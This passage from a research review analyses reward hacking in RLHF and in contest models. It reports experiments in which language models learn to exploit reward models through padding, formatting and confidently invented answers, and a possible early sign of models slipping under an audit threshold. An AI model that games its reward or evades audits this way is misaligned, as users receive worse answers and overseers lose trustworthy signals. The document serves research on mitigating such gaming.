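Hardening can raise quality even when the tolerance limit binds, if it hurts the creator who has the advantage. Suppose a veteran can produce clickbait without effort (γ = 0) while a newcomer has a γ of 0.5. Both have the same cost of quality, t is 1 and α is 0. The newcomer is at a disadvantage, so in equilibrium she makes no effort a third of the time, which lets the veteran work less hard.

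| Veteran's γ | Newcomer's γ | Winner's mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Blocking the veteran's private tricks makes the contest more even and raises quality from 0.41 to 0.44. Making gaming harder only for the newcomer, as secrecy about the ranking formula might, lowers quality to 0.31. Making gaming harder for both still lowers quality, to 0.33. Theorem 4 doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that all creators have the same γ.

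*Multi-activity contests* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where contestants can compete through several activities. Gaming could be one of these activities. Restricting one activity increases the total effort put into the others if and only if the restriction makes the contest more balanced.

But more balance doesn't always increase effort. In a separate paper, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) show that the idea that inequality discourages effort has no robust basis in theory. In one broad class of contest models, differences between contestants can either raise or lower total effort. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, find that when ability varies, sharpening competition by making prizes more unequal can also encourage or deter effort, depending on how likely contestants are to be efficient.

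Data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, suggest that the differences are large. *Performance Manipulation* uses a language model to count the creative techniques and the mechanistic ones, such as brute-force tuning of a model's settings, in each of nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants submitted. The authors checked the counts against human judgments and other language models. High-ability contestants used 50% to 100% more creative techniques than low-ability contestants, depending on the comparison, but about the same number of mechanistic techniques.

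If mechanistic work counts as gaming, these contestants gamed almost equally but differed in how much quality work they did. Calling it gaming is a stretch, though, because tuning often does improve a model. The data also don't show what happens when gaming gets harder. If a competition introduced a rule that made mechanistic work less convenient, researchers could use the same method to separate substitution from scale by counting both kinds of technique before and after. A shift towards creative techniques would suggest substitution, while a fall in both would suggest the scale effect. Separate counts for veterans and newcomers would also show whether the rule had made the contest more even.

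The theorems on quality and welfare in the creators' game concern the equilibrium where identical creators all randomize in the same way. Golrezaei and colleagues use the same kind of equilibrium for contests with almost any set of prizes, partly because players can reach it without coordinating, and prove that there is exactly one for each set. But with three creators, the creators' game also has an equilibrium where one gives up and the other two compete. In that equilibrium, the winner's average quality at t = 1 and α = 0 falls from 0.67 to 0.44 as γ goes from 0 to 0.5. When all three compete, it falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The loss is a third in both cases, so the choice of equilibrium affects the level of quality more than the direction of the change.

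The exception would be if hardening the proxy moved creators from one equilibrium to another, for instance by leading one of them to give up. Following the same creators over time would help detect such a shift. If they all randomize in the same way, each one's quality should vary from video to video, and nobody should stay at the bottom. A group that permanently makes no effort would suggest that the creators are in a different equilibrium, or that some are less able than others. Records of their earlier work could help distinguish the two explanations.

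## Training one model against a reward model: what theory predicts

In RLHF, no rival competes for the reward, and nobody can turn down an answer for having too much padding, because the reward model scores every answer. Effort hardly matters either, since a language model uses as much computation to write a padded sentence as an informative one. The KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the starting model, takes the place of a penalty on effort.

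If no user refuses bad answers, making the proxy reward harder to game can't lower quality through a tolerance limit. It can still lower quality if the answers that game the reward tend to be among the starting model's better ones.

### The policy that training aims for

For a given reward and penalty λ, one policy maximizes the RLHF objective:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/λ)

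In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes training against a reward model as an exponential tilting of the starting distribution. The tilting shifts probability toward answers with higher rewards without reducing any answer's probability to zero. If the reward departs from true quality, the tilting can amplify the error.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives that if the starting model is equally likely to produce two outputs, the odds between them after training depend only on the difference in their rewards, for a given λ. If one scores 2 points higher than the other, it becomes about 7 times as likely at λ = 1 and about 55 times as likely at λ = 0.5. These odds are the same whether the 2 points come from better information or from padding.

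### An example with length and informativeness

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Let q be how informative an answer is and g how long it is, both measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Extra length counts as gaming because it has no value in itself. Both features follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ between them, and the reward is q + κg. Tilting then shifts the averages and leaves the spreads and the correlation as they were:

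gain in quality = (1 + κρ)/λ

gain in gaming = (κ + ρ)/λ

KL distance = (1 + 2κρ + κ²)/(2λ²)

The term κρ is the quality that comes from rewarding length. If informative answers tend to be long (ρ above 0), pushing the model towards longer answers also makes them more informative on average. Lowering κ reduces that push.

Length may also do harm, such as by wasting the reader's time. If each unit does harm h, the true value of an answer is q − hg. The table uses ρ = 0.5 and compares two ways of lowering κ. The developer either leaves λ at 1 or adjusts it so that the model always moves the same KL distance from its starting point.

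| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ fixed at 1: gain in informativeness | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| λ fixed at 1: gain in length | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| λ fixed at 1: KL distance | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| λ fixed at 1: gain in true value, h = 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| λ fixed at 1: gain in true value, h = 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| KL fixed at 1.5: gain in informativeness | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
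| KL fixed at 1.5: gain in length | 1.50 | 1.31 | 0.87 |
| KL fixed at 1.5: gain in true value, h = 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.31 | 1.52 |
| KL fixed at 1.5: gain in true value, h = 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1.08 |

At a fixed λ, removing the reward for length cuts the gain in informativeness by a third. The model has less reward to gain by moving, so it stays closer to its starting point, much as creators who face the scale effect aim for lower scores. Lowering κ by one unit changes true value by (h − ρ)/λ, so hardening the reward makes answers worse overall exactly when the harm h is less than ρ, which is 0.5 here.

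At a fixed KL distance, lowering κ raises quality whatever the correlation between quality and gaming. The gain in quality is √(2 × KL) times the correlation between the reward and quality in the starting model. That correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.94 to 1 as κ falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0. Even at κ = 0, answers get somewhat longer because informative answers tend to be long.

The fixed-λ result follows from the same math as the lone creator's problem. In terms of the two gains, the KL distance is (q² + g² − 2ρqg)/(2(1 − ρ²)), which has the same form as her cost with s = −ρ. A positive correlation therefore makes quality and gaming complements, as a negative s did for her, and in that case her quality also fell when gaming became harder.

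Making padding rarer in the starting model, for example by training it on concise answers first, makes gaming harder (raises γ), because the model has to move further from its starting point to reach a given length. If the correlation stays the same, halving the spread of lengths has the same effect on quality as halving κ.

The fixed-λ rows apply when a developer patches the reward model and reruns training with the old settings. The fixed-KL rows, where hardening helps, apply when the developer adjusts the penalty during training to keep the KL distance near a target, as developers often do (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). In this example, they also apply when the developer rescales each reward model's scores to the same spread over the starting model's answers.

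The conflict disappears when the correlation is negative. Suppose the trick is flattery, and flattering answers tend to be less accurate, with ρ = −0.5. Cutting κ from 1 to 0 at λ = 1 then doubles the gain in quality, from 0.5 to 1. If κ is above 2, training lowers quality.

In this example, quality keeps rising as the penalty shrinks, as long as 1 + κρ is positive, but in experiments it often peaks and then falls. The example assumes normal distributions, for which the relationship between reward and quality is the same at extreme scores as at ordinary ones. That may not hold for real reward models. The formula also describes the optimum of training, and real training usually stops well before reaching it.

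### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate reward model can still make training very slow. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank three answers perfectly, but they differ so little that training moves the model toward the best answer very slowly.

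What matters for speed is the reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers that the model is currently likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time that training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount:

time ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its former value, the minimum time rises tenfold. This bound applies to both true quality and the proxy. A second theorem covers a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every answer. For any starting point, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises quality arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it fast. The inaccurate one ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly but scores one good answer far above all the rest.

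Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's judgments, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from other models. These five were 59% to 66% accurate on Pythia's answers. A sixth reward model ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five.

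Training against the perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality much more slowly than training against less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training data, one of the imperfect reward models raised it more than ArmoRM itself, whose reward variance was only 0.26. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and to raise quality slowly, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold generally.

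The advantage of the less accurate models was also temporary. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and it could fall. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of quality at a smaller KL distance. The less accurate models' advantage was in speed, which matters because developers usually run this kind of training for only a few passes. It also depends on the method. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

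Hardening could slow training in this way. If a model's answers to a question differ mainly in length, a reward model that ignores length will give them similar scores. In the two-feature example, the variance of the scores falls from 3 to 1 as κ goes from 1 to 0. Rescaling the scores restores the overall spread but can't separate answers that the reward model scores equally. Razin and colleagues didn't test hardening itself, so this is an inference from their theorem.

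The best reward model also depends on the language model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models and found that no reward model was best for all of them. For every language model, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise as much.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) refines this by identifying which reward errors do harm. The familiar one is scoring a bad answer above the best one. Another is giving a mediocre score to a bad answer that the starting model produces more often than the best answer. Training can then stall near the bad answer because it still scores above the model's current average.

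Partial hardening can therefore correct which answer has the highest reward but still leave training slow to reach it. Suppose the average score is 0.2, the best answer scores 0.8, and a common padded answer scores 0.9. Cutting the padded answer's score to 0.6 gives the best answer the highest reward, so maximizing the reward no longer leads to padding. But 0.6 is still well above average, so training may first make the padded answer more common and keep it common for a long time. Cutting its score to below 0.2 would avoid this delay.

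### When the KL penalty fails to protect quality

Developers hope a model close to its starting point will stay where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. For any target reward and any KL distance from the starting model, however small, some policy within that distance then exceeds the target. If true quality has a light tail, that policy may be no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

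Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises the average reward by about 1.5, at a KL distance of 0.013. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million one time in a million raises the reward by the same amount, at a KL distance of about 0.00003. With normally distributed scores of the same spread, that increase would require a KL distance of at least 1.5.

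Partial hardening does not prevent this. Halving κ halves every error but leaves the tail heavy, so a policy can compensate by choosing answers whose errors were originally twice as large. Capping the reward prevents it, as Kwa and colleagues point out, but a cap introduces other errors when true value has extremes. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

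If errors have light tails and are independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Both conditions matter. In one of their counterexamples, quality is normally distributed and the reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad answers. Its scores for middling answers (with a quality between −1 and 1) are correct on average but noisy. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, so selecting for them can't push average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

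They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for randomly generated text and for text written by a Llama model mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. The Llama model was very unlikely to produce the best text they found. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL distance of about 13 from the Llama model, but its average reward would be only about 0.03 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out text that exploits the reward models more effectively.

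Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain over-optimization in those two models. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward may make answers worse. In the two-feature example, this dependence corresponds to a positive h or a negative ρ. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

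A good average score on a test set wouldn't reveal a rare but extreme error. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make this point about simulators used to train agents in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one step that an agent learns to reach repeatedly. Dann, Mansour and Mohri propose training the simulator against whichever policy exploits it most.

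Another remedy is to measure distance differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence stops the proxy from rising without limit at a fixed distance. Rényi divergence gives more weight than KL to answers that have become many times more likely. The theorem covers only tails up to a certain heaviness (sub-Weibull), which excludes the 1/t³ example. It limits how far the proxy can inflate but doesn't guarantee that quality will improve.

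### Proxies that match quality only near the starting point

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the premise that designers choose proxies that correlate with success in ordinary behaviour. In one of its simulations, a few automated cars are meant to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds do mean shorter commutes. But cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left the drivers on the ramps stuck.

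Their definition requires only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation, r, across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. Skalse and colleagues use a much stricter definition, under which nearly every proxy is hackable. Under the looser definition, none of the outcomes in the two-feature table is reward hacking, because quality rises above its starting level in all of them.

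Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The distance here is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It averages how many times more likely each of the new policy's outputs has become, and subtracts 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a rare output that has become a million times more likely adds little to it. In the 1/t³ example, the policy with a KL distance of 0.013 has a χ² divergence of about 1,000.

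The theorem suggests a penalty whose strength depends on the proxy's spread and on r. In the two-feature example, that strength is κ√(1 − ρ²), so halving κ halves the penalty needed. Hardening looks so bad in the fixed-λ rows because a developer who hardens the reward but keeps the old penalty is using a stronger penalty than necessary, which lowers quality.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace this guarantee with the exact worst case. They consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and train the policy for the least favourable one:

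true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the two-feature example with κ = 1, quality rises by 0.87 at a KL distance of 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a rise of at least 0.40, and the new formula guarantees at least 0.44. At a distance of 1.5, quality rises by 1.5, but the new formula allows for a loss of up to 0.5. Halving κ guarantees a gain of at least 0.32 at that distance. Hardening the proxy thus lets the developer train further before the formula stops guaranteeing a gain. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in five simulated environments.

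Both guarantees require an estimate of r and apply only to behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows. If the trained policy does something the base policy never does, the correlation gives no information about how bad the result could be.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their χ² penalty in RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so the evidence that χ² works better than KL in RLHF is weak.

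The evidence for a second change is stronger. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation, and Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the policies end up in each situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they differed in a simulation of diabetes care. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Training with the usual penalty didn't improve on the base policy, while training with the new one cut the shortfall in patient health by about a third. The difference should matter more as developers train models to act over many steps.

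### Stopping before quality falls

Quality can also peak and then fall without any extreme errors. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues trained agents on pairs of proxy and true rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. As they increased the optimization pressure step by step, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments.

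They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in the same space. Training first moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction, which raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the side in a direction that still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward.

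In a simplified case, an answer has room for one unit of material, which can be information (q) or padding (g), and the proxy is q + 2g. Starting from an empty answer, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two parts padding for each part information. Quality rises until the answer is full, at q = 1/3. After that, the proxy can rise only if padding replaces information, so quality falls back to zero.

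Lowering κ from 2 to 1.5 raises the peak from 0.33 to 0.40, but quality still falls to zero if training continues. Information starts to replace padding in a full answer only when κ drops below 1, and quality then ends at 1. A developer who stops near the peak therefore benefits from every reduction in κ, while one who trains to the end benefits only if κ falls below 1.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. The developer estimates the largest angle θ that could separate the proxy from the true reward, then stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its gain in the steepest direction. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy would start to fall. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward.

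The rule also stopped many runs that were still improving. On average, the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the size and type of environment. In the simplified case with κ = 0.5, the angle between the proxy and quality is about 27 degrees, and the rule stops training when the answer is full, at q = 0.67, although continuing would have raised quality to 1. It stops there because it has to allow for every true reward within 27 degrees of the proxy, including some that give more weight to padding than to information. The losses tended to be smaller at small angles, so hardening the proxy reduces the loss from early stopping, provided the developer knows that the angle has shrunk. If she underestimates the angle, the rule can fail to protect the true reward.

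A stricter penalty has a similar drawback, because it limits how much the model can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards regions where the reward model is accurate, without keeping the model close to its starting point. Under its assumptions, an overly sharp peak in the proxy reward is a sign that the reward model predicts human preferences badly there, so the method favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly.

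## Training one model against a reward model: what experiments found

In the two-feature calculation, removing the reward for length improves answers if the trained model ends up equally far from its starting point, but can make them worse if the developer leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Most experiments can't test this because they use one reward model and vary only the amount of optimization against it. A few compare reward models that differ in how easy they are to game, and one changes the reward for individual features such as headers.

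### How gold reward rises and falls

Human judgments are too expensive for experiments that need tens of thousands of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as true quality. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons to serve as proxies. They optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold reward.

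They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. The gold reward then followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means quality rises faster at first, and a larger β means over-optimization sets in sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

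Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every proxy size, so the improvement came from a smaller β. The second formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so the peak's position is sensitive to β. If α is 1, for example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL distance of about 7 to about 20 and raises the peak gold reward by about a third.

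More preference data raised gold reward and reduced over-optimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training against the proxy, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

These experiments varied both the proxy and the amount of optimization, mostly with no KL penalty, so we can compare proxies at the same KL distance. At equal distance, better proxies trained better models, as the theory predicts. But a larger proxy trained on more data is better in many ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing one way to game the proxy. When Gao and colleagues kept one proxy and varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the model's KL distance from its starting point. The penalty only made the model stop at a shorter distance, although they warn that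 this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain in quality itself. With M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K:

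gain in gold reward ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that the formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation. By this rule, increasing the data a hundredfold, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6 and the attainable gain by only about 25%. Moving the model much further than log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. The theorem behind the rule gives an upper limit on quality, so a developer can't use it to work out how far a badly biased reward model can pull quality down.

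### A reward that ignores correctness

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used an extreme proxy reward to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed close to zero.

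Accuracy nevertheless fell from 50% to 7%. The true reward fell only slightly because the model had started at chance. Before training, it got 50% of the test questions right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards, it got about 7% right and 4% wrong, for an average of about 0.03, and gave no usable answer to the other 89%.

Sahoo and Shenk say the model learned to avoid committing itself, but they acknowledge that the limit on response length could explain some or all of the collapse. The model had to put its answer at the end and could write at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The reward for length kept rising beyond that limit, so the model filled the space, and its answer may have been cut off. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on only about 35 answers.

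The experiment used one reward, one training run and one KL penalty (0.02), and let the KL distance vary. It shows that optimizing a bad proxy can ruin a model, but not whether a proxy that was harder to game would have done better. Rewarding length only up to what fits in the limit, which the paper recommends, would be an easy way to test this.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that were equally accurate but had different biases. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model. Both reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons, and the researchers reduced the stronger one's training data until both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The gold reward was the average score of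 two larger reward models. Separate AI judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

With all scores on a common scale, they measured how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. A share above 100% means that quality fell.

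By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain was unbacked, but the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, while the unbacked share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the levelling off. In the main runs they fixed the penalty at 0.005 but let the KL distance vary. In an exploratory run with a penalty of 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. This fits the earlier experiments, where gold reward fell further without a penalty.

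To find out what the models had learned, the researchers asked them 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

| Model | Reward model | Unbacked share | Invented details about things that don't exist | Factual questions left unanswered | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
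| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen reward model scored made-up answers stated confidently above honest uncertainty, and models trained against it made up more answers. Models trained against the Llama reward model typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving one. As a result, they made up fewer answers but were useless for most factual questions.

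Correct answers became less frequent in all four cases, even though the gold reward had risen over training. The prompts used to measure gold reward rarely included questions of this kind, so the average can level off even when one type of answer has become much worse.

Both reward models also failed to penalize answers that adopted a user's mistaken suggestion. Training didn't make these answers more common, however, because neither reward model scored them higher than answers that didn't adopt it. An error in a reward model therefore makes bad answers more common only if it causes them to score higher than good ones.

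Wang and colleagues deleted particular features from finished answers and rescored what remained to see how much of the unbacked reward came from each. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward when both models were Qwen, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Length accounted for 14% to 30%, but that estimate is based on correlations and overlaps with the share from formatting.

Accuracy alone therefore didn't predict which tricks a language model would learn from a reward model. It may better predict how much gaming to expect, because the two reward models produced similar unbacked shares for each language model (41% and 43% for Qwen, 61% and 66% for Llama). Gao and colleagues likewise found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well.

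Training the reward model on more data reduced the unbacked share of the gain. Wang and colleagues took 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The unbacked share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. The KL distance is at most about 3.2 whichever reward model is used, so this comparison is close to the fixed-distance case in the theory. However, a smaller unbacked share doesn't by itself mean a larger gain in quality.

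The reward models scored answers from language models in their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but optimization didn't widen that advantage. The experiments therefore found no sign that a language model can more easily exploit a reward model from its own family.

### Audits, length penalties and combined reward models

Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce gaming in the runs where both models were Qwen. In the random audits, the gold reward models checked a fraction of the training answers. An audited answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty if its unbacked reward was unusually high. When audits were ten times as frequent, the researchers made the penalty ten times smaller, so the expected penalty stayed the same.

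A targeted audit instead checked answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. The researchers also tried a length penalty, and a reward equal to the lower of the two reward models' scores. All these runs used a KL penalty of 0.005 and let the trained model's distance from the starting model vary. Audits feed the gold reward into training, so the main measure of quality was how often AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

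| Method | Answers audited | Preferred to the starting model | Unbacked share | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 66.6% | 41% | 424 |
| Length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 60% | 152 |
| Lower of two scores | 0% | 61.4% | 22% | 728 |
| Random audits, large fines | 2% | 67.2% | 20% | 479 |
| Random audits, medium fines | 5% | 70.9% | 21% | 416 |
| Random audits, small fines | 20% | 71.4% | 11% | 504 |
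| Random audits, no fines | 5% | 68.0% | 37% | 423 |
| Targeted audits | 8% | 73.1% | 5% | 470 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −26% | 525 |

Reducing gaming didn't reliably improve the answers. Auditing 2% of answers halved the unbacked share but left the judges' preference almost unchanged. Combining two reward models also roughly halved the unbacked share, but the judges liked the answers less than before, even though the gold reward rose slightly, from 1.67 to 1.78. Only two runs used this combination, and the judges rated them quite differently.

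Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the judges' preference by about 4 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). The researchers attribute part of this effect to the training algorithm, because one very large fine can dominate an update. Audits at a 5% rate without fines added 1.4 points, so the benefit came mostly from the fines rather than from the extra information about quality.

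Targeted audits gave the best result apart from using the gold reward throughout, but they covered more answers than planned. The researchers set the audit rate at 5% of answers, and it rose to about 8% as the two reward models disagreed more. Per audit, targeted and random audits were about equally effective. A small surplus of answers, about 4%, fell just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit. This could be an early sign of evasion, but the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

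The length penalty did worst. It cut answers to 152 tokens, well below the starting model's 240 or so, and lowered both the judges' preference and the gold reward, probably partly because some of the reward for length was deserved. In these runs, the gold reward also rose with length among answers to the same prompt, about a third as steeply as the proxy reward. A penalty that removes more than the excess two thirds of the proxy's slope discourages useful detail.

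*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also found little benefit from correcting for length. A correction changed how win rates varied with KL distance but did not reduce over-optimization, and may have made it worse. A simple penalty affects every long answer, even when the length is justified. Neither study rules out more careful corrections, such as ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues that separates length from other features within the reward model.

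### Changing the reward for single features

In the most direct test so far, the same research group raised or lowered how much a reward model favours particular features (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*). To measure this, they deleted a feature from an answer, left the rest unchanged and recorded how far the score dropped. They call this drop the feature's "price", and it plays the role of κ.

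The researchers changed how much the Qwen reward model from the earlier study rewarded four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. They retrained it on additional pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, with the preference labels shifted towards or away from that feature. The eight edited reward models had different combinations of higher and lower rewards for these features. A ninth, the placebo, was retrained the same way but without the shift in labels.

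The researchers took six Qwen models that had already learned to game the original reward model over 600 steps, and trained each for 200 more steps against each of the nine reward models. All 54 runs used a KL penalty of 0.005, but the KL distance could vary. The researchers fixed their predictions before the runs began.

The main analysis leaves out two of the eight cases because many of their answers grew until they hit the length limit. Both edits had reduced the reward for headers and increased the reward for summaries, so the remaining results may understate how much harm such an edit can do. The table shows the other six cases in standard deviations relative to the placebo.

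| Price of headers | Price of lists | Use of headers | Use of lists | Length | Gold reward, steps 20–30 | Gold reward, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | −0.28 | −1.45 | −0.19 | +1.28 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| −0.87 | +0.44 | −1.72 | +1.95 | +1.54 | +0.01 | −0.22 |
| +0.74 | −0.20 | +1.02 | −0.30 | +1.18 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| +0.67 | −0.22 | +0.37 | −0.52 | +0.54 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| +0.65 | +0.34 | +1.26 | +2.05 | +2.01 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
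| +0.60 | +0.24 | +0.51 | +0.57 | +0.81 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The edit in the first row comes closest to hardening, because it lowered the reward for headers, lists and summaries together. The models used far fewer headers and wrote much longer answers. Gold reward barely changed at first and later fell.

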